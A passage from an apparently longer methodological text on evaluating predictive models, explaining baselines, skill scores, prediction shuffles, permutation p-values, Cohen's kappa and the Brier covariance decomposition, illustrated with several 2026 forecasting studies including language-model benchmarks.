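Choosing the model is as error-prone as choosing the baseline, and a large study of life outcomes shows how much this can matter. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey that follows children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. From data collected between birth and age 9, the researchers predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to whether the child had ever been suspended from school. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and selected the best. Their benchmark was a regression on the single feature with the strongest linear association with the outcome.

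Cantrell and colleagues scored predictions by R², the share of a constant forecast's squared error that a model removes. The constant was the average outcome in the training data, so R² is a skill score. The median R² of the selected models was only 0.03. They then defined "skill" as the R² of the selected model minus that of the one-feature regression, a plain difference rather than a share of the error the regression left. The median skill was 0.01. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain over the one-feature regression was 0.06.

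For 31% of the outcomes the gain was negative, even though the one-feature regression was among the candidates. The researchers used nested cross-validation. They divided the families into five parts, held one out, and divided the rest into five again to choose a model. They then scored the chosen model on the held-out part and repeated this for each of the five parts. With about 2,100 families and weak signals, a worse model could look best by luck during selection and then score below the benchmark on the held-out part. The benchmark avoided most of this risk because its form was fixed and only the feature could vary.

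If the researchers had picked the winner on the held-out data, the gain could never have been negative, because they could have picked the benchmark itself. The negative results are therefore a sign of honest scoring. The researchers also set aside the other half of the families, about 2,100 more, for a single run after peer review.

By coincidence, the selected model also did no better than the training average (an R² of zero or less) for 31% of outcomes. This is a separate comparison, and the two groups may contain different outcomes.

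A positive gain over a one-feature benchmark can also mislead. For measured height at age 15, the selected model had an R² of 0.62 and the benchmark 0.33. This was one of the largest gains in the study, but only because the benchmark was weak. Its single feature was the child's sex, so it predicted one average height for boys and another for girls. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9, the regression also reached 0.62.

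The study covers one survey and standard algorithms, and the researchers expect that flexible models may gain more from larger administrative records. But poor modelling is unlikely to explain the result, because the selected models did about as well as the winners of an earlier competition on the outcomes that both studies covered. In that competition, hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes from the same survey.

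### Raising the bar

A skill score can fall a long way when a better rule replaces the naive one as the baseline. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf-Bench*, tested forecasters on 37,665 tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task gives the history of a quantity and the past and future values of the settings that drive it. The naive forecast repeats the quantity's last value and ignores the settings, while a linear regression uses them.

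| Forecaster | Skill against the last value | Skill against linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| TimesFM-3 (pretrained on time series) | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| TiRex-2 (pretrained on time series) | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| XGBoost (a sum of small decision trees) | 42.9% | 21.9% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 0% |

The models' ranking stayed the same, but this is weak evidence that the choice of baseline is harmless. The benchmark scores each model by the geometric mean of the ratios of its error to the baseline's. Changing the baseline divides every model's score by the same number, except where extreme ratios are capped, so the ranking can hardly change.

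The choice of baseline can greatly change comparisons between types of task. In half the design, called Replay, the future settings repeat ones from the history. In the other half, called Novel, they go beyond anything in the history. Measured against the last value, every model does much worse on Novel tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 drops from 84.8% to 50.3%. But linear regression also drops, from 49.0% to −6.7%. Measured against linear regression, TimesFM-3 and three other pretrained models do about as well on Novel tasks as on Replay tasks, or better.

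Ashok and colleagues keep the last value as their main reference because it makes the same forecast for both futures, which is a good reason when the aim is to compare the two. Someone deciding whether to use a model on one type of task needs the strongest simple alternative for that type. In this study it is XGBoost, whose skill relative to the last value is 65.0% on Replay tasks and 6.7% on Novel ones. Dividing the error ratios gives Claude a skill of roughly 57% and 47% relative to XGBoost. Claude still clearly outperforms it on both, but the gap between Claude's two scores shrinks from 34 points to about ten.

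A weak reference can also make the less impressive of two results look better. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to forecast the training runs of other language models. Each forecasting model received the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description and code, and predicted the rest. The skill score again uses the last value as its reference.

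On loss curves, which track a model's errors and usually fall smoothly, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66 against a baseline that repeats the last value. That baseline is poor for a curve that is still falling. LC-PFN, a program that extrapolates the curve using no other information about the experiment, reached 0.62, so the language model's skill against LC-PFN is only about 0.1. Reward curves from reinforcement learning are noisier. On those, the best curve fitter in the main comparison reached 0.13 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43, which is a skill of about a third against the fitter. Claude's 0.43 is therefore better evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.66 that a language model has learned something about training beyond the shape of the curve. Zhao and colleagues also found that Claude's skill on reward curves fell to 0.33 when they withheld the description and code.

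The reward figures leave out 17 of the 150 runs. In those runs, the curve stayed flat after the part the forecaster saw, so repeating the last value made no error and the error ratio was undefined. Leaving them out makes every other method look slightly better by comparison.

The last-value baseline was hardest to beat when forecasting the progress of single AI research agents. Their curves show the best score so far, which stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. The models predicted gains that never came, so GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.11 and Claude Opus 5 had −0.05, though chance could explain both differences from zero.

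Strong baselines take work to build, which is one reason why researchers leave them out. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, gave the job to Claude Opus 5. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had proposed a deep-learning method. They measured the result by what they call simple baseline strength:

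(simple baseline − trivial predictor) / (deep-learning method − trivial predictor)

The baseline's strength is its skill score, with the published method's score in place of a perfect score. If a trivial predictor scores 0.50, the simple baseline 0.88 and the published method 0.90, the strength is (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.38 / 0.40 = 95%.

Claude made five independent attempts at each task, and the researchers used the median score from the attempts that produced one. Taking the best score on the test set would have inflated the result. Across the 36 tasks, baseline strength had a median of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7%, and the baseline matched or beat the published method on 12. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting these as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

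Some of these baselines were not very simple, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library. The prompt asked for a reasonable baseline, and the main limits were 30 minutes of computing and no graphics processors or pretrained models. The task documents usually gave the published score, so Claude often knew the target, though it never had the test answers. The strength was below 50% on six tasks, all of which used raw sequences or molecular structures as input. A strength near 100% suggests that a task did not need the new method. The new method may still have learned something, because both predictors may be far better than the trivial one.

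### Losses inside an average

A model can pass the threshold on average while losing to a simple rule on many tasks. In WhatIf-Bench, all seven pretrained time-series models have higher overall skill than XGBoost, but on the data-centre tasks alone, XGBoost reaches 58.2% and beats four of the seven, including TimesFM-3 at 56.0%.

A small study of eating habits has the same problem. In *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 78 people wearable cameras that took pictures while they ate. For each of 173 eating episodes, the participants answered six questions about how they would have responded to a phone message encouraging them to eat differently. The researchers then tested whether a model could predict the answers from the pictures, first on the original five-point scale and then as "agree"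 or "not agree". The majority baseline always predicted the most common answer in the training data.

| Question | Five answers: majority | Five answers: model | Two answers: majority | Two answers: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Would notice the message | 27.2% | 23.3% | 68.2% | 85.7% |
| 2. Would open it | 35.8% | 46.7% | 59.0% | 84.0% |
| 3. Could change types of food | 30.6% | 40.0% | 71.1% | 63.6% |
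| 4. Could change the amount | 39.3% | 30.0% | 56.6% | 74.4% |
| 5. Could change the way of eating | 41.0% | 56.7% | 60.1% | 80.0% |
| 6. Motivated to change | 30.1% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 62.5% |
| Average | 34.0% | 40.1% | 59.7% | 75.0% |

The model does better than the baseline on both averages but worse in three of the twelve comparisons: questions 1 and 4 with five answer options, and question 3 with two. For a designer who wants to predict on the five-point scale whether people would notice a message, a baseline that ignores the pictures works better than the model.

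Question 6 has only two possible answers, so always predicting the more common one would be right at least half the time. The majority baseline gets 43.4%. It can fall below 50% because it takes the majority answer from one group of participants and predicts it for another. When the classes are nearly equal, a test group with more "agree" answers leaves fewer of them in the training group, so the baseline picks the wrong class. The model's 62.5% should be compared with a threshold of at least 50%.

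The percentages also suggest that the model and the baseline faced different test items. On the five-point scale, all six of the baseline's scores match whole numbers of episodes out of 173, while the model's match 7, 14, 12, 9, 17 and 13 out of 30. If the model did face only 30 episodes, it won by about three to five episodes each time it beat the baseline on that scale. Li, Huang and colleagues call the study preliminary, and the individual rows support that better than the averages do.

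### Baselines for questions about future events

People who test forecasts of events often compare the Brier score with 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. That baseline assumes a base rate of one half, so it is easy to beat when most questions resolve "no". Such questions are common on forecasting sites, where a typical question asks whether something will happen by a certain date. If 15% of the events happen, a forecaster who gives each event a 10% chance scores 0.13. That is about half of 0.25 but slightly worse than the 0.1275 from always forecasting the 15% base rate.

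Early tests of language models had this problem. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2, a Google model with training data up to July 2022, on events from a prediction market for Google employees. The model did not consistently outperform the human traders. Follow-up experiments suggested that it tended to call most events unlikely, which earns a good Brier score when most events don't happen. The finding is now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old.

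Pratt and colleagues proposed a weighted Brier score, which gives equal weight to the average score for events that happened and the average for events that did not. No constant forecast can score below 0.25 on this measure, so 0.25 is a sensible threshold. However, the weighted score rewards forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. If 10% of events happen overall, a forecaster who believes that one event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score by answering 79%. The weighted score can reveal a tendency to predict "no", but it should not replace the ordinary Brier score.

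The simplest remedy is to keep the Brier score and change the reference forecast. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models only the text of 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, the base-rate forecast scored 0.216, which implies that about a third of the questions resolved one way and two thirds the other.

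| Model | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.06 | −0.08 |

All four models beat 0.25. The smaller Qwen model does significantly worse than the base rate, and the larger one does not differ significantly from it. The base rate came from the test questions themselves, which slightly favours the baseline. The lack of market prices is a larger gap in the comparison, and Li, Li and Cong list it among their limitations. Copying the market price would probably have beaten the base rate by a wide margin.

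The price must come from the same time as the model's forecast. A model that forecasts a week later may win because it had access to an extra week of news. Pratt and colleagues used human and model forecasts from the same day, just after the model's training data ended, so that both were based on similar information.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a regularly updated test with two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Dataset questions come from series such as share prices and protest counts, and ask, for instance, whether a value will be higher on a later date. The main baselines were human. On 200 questions, the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.096, and the median forecast of 500 members of the public scored 0.121. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best language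 model at the time, scored 0.122 with access to the crowd's forecasts on market questions and 0.136 without it. If a model receives the crowd forecast as an input, comparing it with a 50% forecast credits the model with the crowd's knowledge.

Two scoring rules in ForecastBench also affect the baselines. When a system leaves a market question blank, Karger and colleagues fill in the crowd forecast, so that nobody gains an advantage by copying it from the website. For a blank dataset question, they fill in 50%. Until a market question resolves, they score forecasts by their squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. If the crowd stands at 10%, a forecast of 50% scores 0.4² = 0.16 instead of the usual 0.25, while a copy of the crowd forecast scores close to zero. A model that has good reason to disagree with the crowd therefore scores worse until the outcome is known.

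In a later study, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a language-model agent that searches the web and updates a written summary of its evidence. (This is a computer scientist, not the Murphy who wrote about Finley.) The test used 400 ForecastBench questions from two dates in late 2025. The baseline, which used no language model, copied the crowd's forecast (the market price) for market questions. For dataset questions, it gave the base rate for the question's source and type. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where 100 is perfect and a constant 50% forecast gets 50.

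| Forecaster | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every question | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Market price plus base rates | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| The agent | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

The agent beat the baseline by a statistically significant 3.4 points overall. Three other agents, Cassi, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, did not significantly beat the baseline overall, and Foresight scored below it. All four agents received the crowd forecast for market questions, so they had to improve on that forecast to beat the baseline there.

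Most of the evidence for the agent comes from the dataset questions, where it led by 4.5 points. Its 2.3-point lead on market questions was not significant and came entirely from the second of two dates, when it led by 5.1 points; on the first, it trailed by 0.1. The market-question results convert back to Brier scores of about 0.026 for the agent and about 0.034 for the market price. The agent's skill score is 0.90 against a 50% forecast but 0.23 against the price, so most of its apparent skill on these questions was already in the price.

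The baseline is weaker for dataset questions, because a base rate for a whole type of question ignores the history of the particular series. A stronger rule would count how often that series rose over past periods of the same length. If a share price rose in 58% of past 30-day periods, the rule would forecast a 58% chance of a rise. Murphy's agent has tools for fetching such histories, and part of its lead may come from regularities that this rule would also capture.

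## Shuffling the model's own predictions

The baselines so far come from outside the model, from class frequencies, simple rules or market prices. A model can beat them partly because it predicts "up" about as often as prices rise, or because its forecasts are about the right size. Neither requires it to tell one item from another. A prediction shuffle isolates the ability to tell items apart by using the model's own outputs, randomly reassigned among the items, as the null. Gilbert's random placement of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts was an early version.

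### How the shuffle works

1. Run the trained model once on the test set and keep the list of predictions.
2. Deal those predictions out to the items in random order, one to each item.
3. Score the result against the real outcomes, with the same metric as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Compare the model's real score with the shuffled scores.

Shuffling the model's predictions changes only which item each prediction is paired with. It doesn't change how often the model predicts each class, its average forecast, or the spread of its forecasts around that average.

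The average shuffled score needs no simulation. In a random deal, each of the n predictions is equally likely to land on each of the n items. If s(p, y) is the score of prediction p when the outcome is y, the expected shuffled score is the average over all n² pairs of a prediction and an outcome:

(1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(pᵢ, yⱼ).

This holds for any metric that averages the scores of single items, such as accuracy, the Brier score and log loss.

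Suppose a model gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first event happens. Its Brier score is (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.11. A random shuffle is equally likely to pair any forecast with any outcome, so the expected shuffled score is the average squared error over all nine pairs. The squared errors of the three forecasts add up to 0.93 whether the outcome is 1 or 0, so this average is (3 × 0.93) / 9 = 0.31. The model scores much better than its shuffled forecasts do on average, but three events are far too few to rule out luck.

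### The permutation p-value

The null hypothesis here is that the predictions have no connection with the outcomes. If it is true, the real assignment is just one more random deal, and its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the B shuffled scores. If b of the shuffles score at least as well as the real predictions, the permutation p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

With 9,999 shuffles, of which 24 do at least as well as the model, p = 25 / 10,000 = 0.0025.

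Many researchers leave out the added ones and report b / B. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed that this makes false positives too common. With 20 shuffles, b / B is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. A worthless model gets one of those two values 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, almost double the intended 5%. The problem is worse with many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, and none of them has any effect, about 30 will still get a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

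Even if no shuffle matches the model, the formula can't give a p-value below 1 / (B + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.001 for 999. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) used 200 permutations, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. The researchers retrained their model on scrambled outcomes each time, which is a different control, but the minimum is calculated the same way. A p-value at the minimum means only that B was too small to measure anything rarer. More shuffles also make the p-value more precise. If the true value is 0.05, the standard error is about 0.007 with 999 shuffles and about 0.002 with 9,999.

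A small test set also limits how low the p-value can go, however many shuffles someone runs. The three forecasts above can be ordered in six ways, and two of these give the best possible score, because swapping 0.5 and 0.2 between the two events that didn't happen doesn't change the score. The p-value therefore can't go much below 1/3.

Random shuffles can also repeat one another or reproduce the real order by accident, which makes the formula's p-value slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth calculated this effect for two groups of five, which can be arranged in 252 ways. If none of 100 random shuffles does as well as the real data, the formula gives 0.0099 and the exact value is 0.0080. With more than a few dozen items, there are so many arrangements that the difference is negligible. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proofs and the conditions under which the formula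 is exact.

The argument requires a model that had no access to the test outcomes. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) gives the reasoning for a test of whether two samples differ. After training, the learned function is fixed and treats every held-out observation the same way, so under the null hypothesis every ordering of the scores is equally likely. This fails on the training items, because a model that has memorised their labels will easily outperform its own shuffled predictions. The hold-out version also takes less compute than a permutation test with cross-validation. *Machine-Learning Tests for Effects on Multiple Outcomes* (2017) points out that the hold-out version never requires refitting the model, while the cross-validated test refits it on every fold for every permutation.

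The items must also be interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Phipson and Smyth advise geneticists to permute samples rather than genes, because genes tend to vary together. The same problem arises with shares that fall on the same day, and one remedy is to shuffle predictions only within a date or industry.

### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

For accuracy, the expected shuffled score is the same sum as for any guesser that ignores the items. With pₖ as class k's share of the outcomes and qₖ as its share of the model's predictions, it is

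p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen used the same sum in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. Some agreement will occur by chance, and he calculated it from "the joint probabilities of the marginals", in words that *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) quotes. The marginals are the shares of each category for each person. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the real agreement closes:

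kappa = (accuracy − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

When a model replaces one person and the real outcomes replace the other, kappa is therefore a skill score whose baseline is the prediction shuffle. JWGFVR list kappa as another name for the Heidke skill score, so Finley's score of 0.36 was a kappa.

Suppose a model predicts "up" for 70% of shares, 60% of all the shares rise, and the model is right 57% of the time. Shuffling its predictions would give an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. The model beats that by three percentage points, for a kappa of 0.03 / 0.46 = 0.07. But it is less accurate than always predicting "up", which would be right 60% of the time.

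These percentages imply that 62% of shares rise after an "up" and 55% after a "down", which explains both results. The model has some information, but even after a "down", a share is more likely to rise than to fall, so replacing every "down" with an "up" would raise the accuracy. A constant forecast of "up" is more accurate than the model, but its kappa is 0 and its p-value is 1 because shuffling identical predictions changes nothing.

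A larger test set gives stronger evidence that the predictions are associated with the outcomes, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. Suppose the model is three points ahead of the shuffle and three points behind "always up" at every test size. The p-value for its lead over the shuffle is about 0.2 with 200 shares, about 0.02 with 1,000, and far below one in a million with 10,000.

Kappa also depends on how often the model makes each prediction. Suppose a second model is also right 57% of the time on the same shares but predicts "up" for only 30% of them. Its shuffled accuracy is 46%, so its kappa is 0.20, three times the first model's. Its predictions are more strongly associated with the outcomes, since 78% of shares rise after an "up" and 52% after a "down". But anyone who acts on the predictions as given will be right equally often with either model. Shuffling keeps a model's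 poor choice of frequencies in the baseline, so the comparison does not penalize the model for it.

Economists often test directional forecasts with a formula instead of a simulation. One example is the Pesaran–Timmermann test, which *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (2023) applies to economic forecasts. Under the null hypothesis that predictions and outcomes are independent, the test statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A significant result, like beating the shuffled predictions, is evidence only that predictions and outcomes are related.

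*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) describes a real case where that limit matters. An early version of the project fine-tuned TimesFM on US share prices and reported about 80% accuracy on only about 45 test windows. Cheung recreated the conditions on a full set of shares that the model had not trained on. Over 128 trading days, the model got the direction right 62.6% of the time, but 70.4% of the windows ended higher, so always predicting "up" would have been almost eight points more accurate. The model would still beat its own shuffled predictions if it predicted "up" less than about 81% of the time. In a stricter benchmark with three successive test periods, Cheung found no reliable lead over "always up" at any horizon from 2 to 128 days.

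When answers rarely repeat, the shuffled score is close to zero and almost any success counts as evidence. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tried to decode the hidden computation the language model Kimi K2 performs while processing meaningless filler tokens. For each example, the researchers extracted a list of 50 decoded tokens and had a second language model judge it. On a task that required two facts, the top-10 hit rate was 92.4%. When they gave each example the list from another example in the same task, the rate dropped to 0.6%. The judge was therefore not recovering answers from the task description or from words common to all the lists. No constant answer could score much higher than the shuffle here, unlike in a task where 60% of the answers are "up".

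### The Brier score and twice the covariance

For probabilities, the effect of shuffling has an exact formula. Let F be the forecasts and Y the outcomes, coded 1 or 0. The psychologist J. Frank Yates split the Brier score into four parts in 1982, and Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, sets out the derivation:

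Brier = Var(F) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(F, Y) + (mean of F − mean of Y)².

The variances measure how spread out the forecasts and outcomes are, and the last term is the bias. The covariance is positive if the model tends to give higher probabilities to events that happen.

Shuffling doesn't change the means or variances. Over all n² pairs, each forecast is paired with each outcome equally often, so the covariance is zero. The expected shuffled score is therefore Var(F) + Var(Y) + bias², which is worse than the model's score by twice the original covariance. In the example with three events, the original covariance is 0.1, so the score rises from 0.11 to 0.31.

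The base-rate forecast has no variance, covariance or bias, so its score is just Var(Y) = r(1 − r). The two comparisons have different conditions:

- The model beats its shuffle if Cov(F, Y) > 0.
- The model beats the base-rate forecast if 2 Cov(F, Y) > Var(F) + bias².

A model with a positive covariance can easily fail the second condition. Take a base rate of 0.3, a forecast variance of 0.06, a covariance of 0.02 and no bias:

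| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.06 + 0.21 − 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Its shuffle | 0.06 + 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Base rate for every item | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model gives an average probability of 37% to events that happen and 27% to those that don't, so its forecasts do carry information. But their standard deviation is 24 points, which is much too large for a 10-point difference.

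Pulling each forecast towards the base rate fixes this. If the forecasts keep only a fraction λ of their distance from the base rate, the Brier score becomes 0.21 − 0.04λ + 0.06λ². The best λ is Cov(F, Y) / Var(F) = 1/3, which gives a score of 0.203 and beats the base rate's 0.21. In practice, λ has to be chosen on the validation set. This adjustment improves the forecasts without changing the information in them, yet it shrinks the gap between the real and shuffled scores from 0.040 to 0.013. The size of the gap is a poor measure of quality because it grows as the forecasts are moved further from the base rate, even when that makes them worse.

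Yates similarly concluded that forecasters should keep the variance of their forecasts as low as they can without giving up covariance with the outcomes. Hebling Vieira regroups the terms to show that a perfect forecaster's probabilities would vary as much as the outcomes do. Imperfect forecasters' probabilities should vary less. If the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is ρ, the best standard deviation for the forecasts is ρ times that of the outcomes. In the example, ρ is 0.18 and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 46 points, so the forecasts' standard deviation should be about 8 points.

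The same conflict between baselines can occur with other scores. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) proves that no score that averages over items can be both proper and equitable. A proper score never rewards people for reporting a probability they don't believe. An equitable score gives every unskilled forecast, constant or random, the same expected result. With a proper score such as the Brier score, some unskilled forecasts are therefore harder to beat than others, and a system may beat random probabilities but lose to a constant one.

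They advise requiring a model to beat the best unskilled forecast. For the Brier score and log loss, that forecast is always a constant, because replacing scattered guesses with their average improves the expected score. The majority baseline is likewise at least as accurate as any shuffle. *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning, arguing that the proper uninformed baseline is a predictor with no access to the features, not one that works with permuted features or labels. The shuffle tests whether predictions and outcomes are associated, but a useful model still has to beat the base-rate forecast.

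### Permuting or drawing fresh predictions

Some researchers generate new random predictions instead of permuting the model's own. For example, the "stratified" dummy classifier in the Python library scikit-learn is a frequency-matched guesser that draws each label independently, using the class frequencies of the training set. A shuffle instead keeps the exact number of times the model predicted each class.

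Shuffling preserves how often the model predicts each class, whereas a stratified classifier copies the class frequencies in the training data. Suppose 60% of shares rose in both the training and test data. The stratified classifier predicts "up" 60% of the time and has an expected accuracy of 52%. If the model predicts "up" 70% of the time, its shuffled predictions have an expected accuracy of 54%. A model with accuracy between 52% and 54% may beat the stratified classifier because it predicts "up" more often.

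Drawing predictions independently from the model's own frequencies removes this difference and gives the same expected accuracy and Brier score as the shuffle. But the number of "up" calls still varies from draw to draw, which adds a modest amount of noise when the classes are balanced and a large amount when one is rare. With 1,000 items, 100 of them positive, and a model that calls 100 positive, the standard deviation of accuracy is 0.57 percentage points for the shuffle and 0.95 for independent draws. Much of the spread with independent draws comes from the varying number of positive calls, and it can hide a real association.

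Shuffling a model's yes-or-no predictions is equivalent to using the Dutch Draw classifier of van de Bijl and colleagues with k set to the model's number of positive predictions. The hypergeometric formula then gives the p-value without simulation, so the number of shuffles, B, doesn't limit how small it can be. Shuffling is more useful for probabilities, predicted sizes and unusual scoring rules, where no such formula is readily available.

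### A stock-forecasting sandbox

Shuffling the model's predictions was informative in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), partly because the paper's scoring rule is unusual. The study uses a sandbox built around the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. In each task, a language model receives a stock, a date and a horizon of 1 to 126 trading days. It can look up prices, indicators and news available by that date, and then predicts the stock's return.

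The score depends on both direction and size. A forecast with the wrong sign, or of exactly zero, gets 0. A forecast p with the right sign gets

100 × 2 × min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|),

where y is the actual return. If a stock rises by 5%, a forecast of +3% earns 75 points, +0.5% earns 18 and −1% earns nothing.

Guo and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 3,807 tasks from 2011 to 2023. They first trained the models to imitate worked examples from a teacher with access to the outcomes, after removing examples that leaked future information. They then used reinforcement learning, with the forecast score as the main reward. The test set had 396 tasks with decision dates from May 2025 to June 2026. Before training, the smaller model scored 24.0 and the larger one 27.4; afterwards they scored 47.0 and 54.7. The best outside model, GLM-5.3, scored 52.4.

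The researchers then checked whether the 8B model had learned anything besides how large its forecasts should be. Training had raised its median forecast from 14% to 79% of the size of the actual move. They multiplied the untrained model's forecasts by constants fitted on validation data, and shuffled the trained model's forecasts among tasks with the same horizon. Shuffling across all horizons would have assigned six-month forecasts to one-day tasks, making the null too easy to beat.

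| Forecasts | Direction right | Size agreement when right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B | 65.1% | 36.8 | 24.0 |
| Untrained, one scaling factor | 65.1% | 48.5 | 31.6 |
| Untrained, one factor per horizon | 65.1% | 52.5 | 34.2 |
| Trained 8B, shuffled within horizon | 51.2% | 55.3 | 28.3 |
| Trained 8B | 72.1% | 65.2 | 47.0 |
| Momentum | 60.0% | 70.0 | 42.0 |

The shuffled forecasts scored 28.3, compared with 24.0 for the untrained model, even though they were assigned to the wrong stocks and got the direction right only about half the time. The untrained model got the direction right in almost two thirds of tasks, but scored little because its forecasts were so small. Comparing the model before and after training therefore combines the effects of better judgement and larger forecasts. Guo and colleagues attribute 84.5% of the gain to better agreement on size.

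Rescaling the untrained forecasts separately for each horizon recovers about 10 of the 23 points gained in training, so scale explains only part of the gain. The trained model is also better at predicting which stocks will move a lot. The rank correlation between the size of its forecasts and the size of the actual moves is 0.31, compared with 0.06 before training and 0.02 after the shuffle.

The 18.7-point gap between the trained model and its shuffle is too large to be chance. Scores between 0 and 100 that average 28.3 have a standard deviation of at most 45, so the average of 396 shuffled scores has a standard error of at most about 2.3 points. The model also beats a constant forecast. Prices rose in 51% of tasks, so an always-positive forecast would need a size agreement of 92 to reach 47.0, which a single number per horizon could hardly achieve when returns vary so much. The trained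 model leads momentum, the strongest simple rule, by only five points.

### What screening by outcome does

Guo and colleagues kept a task only if the evidence available on the decision date supported the move that followed, so the 396 tasks were not a random sample. Task selection depended partly on the outcome, even though the models were never shown it.

Screening of this kind can create an association where none exists. Suppose the next moves of 400 stocks are coin tosses, so momentum predicts about 200 of them correctly. The screen keeps 90 of the tasks momentum gets right but only 40 of those it gets wrong, because the evidence and the outcome tend to disagree in the latter. Momentum is now right on 90 of 130 tasks, or 69%. Shuffling the predictions gives about 50% accuracy, and the p-value is well below one in a thousand, even though the moves were unpredictable.

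The shuffle can't detect the problem because the association is real among the tasks that remain. The screen created it by selecting tasks based on the evidence and the outcome together. A small p-value on screened tasks is therefore no evidence that the model could forecast stocks chosen in advance.

Guo and colleagues also tested six forecasters on all 412 candidate tasks from the final test period, March to June 2026, of which 130 had passed the screen. We can calculate the average for the 282 rejected tasks from their averages for the full set and for the tasks that passed.

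| Forecaster | 130 screened tasks | All 412 tasks | 282 rejected tasks (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B | 54.23 | 35.17 | 26.4 |
| Momentum | 42.48 | 28.33 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.61 | 26.55 | 21.0 |
| Trained 8B | 46.52 | 25.91 | 16.4 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 36.17 | 25.25 | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.09 | 19.27 | 15.2 |

On the screened tasks, the trained 8B model leads momentum by four points, but on all the candidates it trails by 2.4 (25.91 to 28.33). Momentum involves no training, yet it also loses 14 points when the rejected tasks are added back, so much of its score on the screened tasks came from the selection. The two trained models lose the most, 19 and 21 points. They were trained on tasks screened the same way, where following the evidence usually worked, and this may have made their forecasts too confident for ordinary tasks.

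The 30B model still beats momentum by 6.8 points on all the candidates. That lead is much better evidence of forecasting ability than its score of 54.7 on the main test, though it comes from only four months of decisions.

For the 8B model, the most useful missing number is a shuffled score on the 412 tasks. The 28.3 from the main test can't be used instead, because the actual moves may differ in size between the two sets. A shuffled score around 20 would mean the model still has some information about individual stocks, though less than momentum provides, while a score around 26 would show no sign of such information. Researchers who want to focus on predictable cases can avoid this uncertainty by screening only on what was known at the decision date, such as the strength of the recent trend or the amount of news.

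## Retraining on randomised labels

A prediction shuffle can show that a model's outputs are related to the outcomes, but not whether the model learned this ability from its training labels or had it before training. To find out, researchers run a randomised-label control, in which they train a second copy in the same way but on scrambled labels. If the copy scores as well as the original, the true labels added nothing to the original's score.

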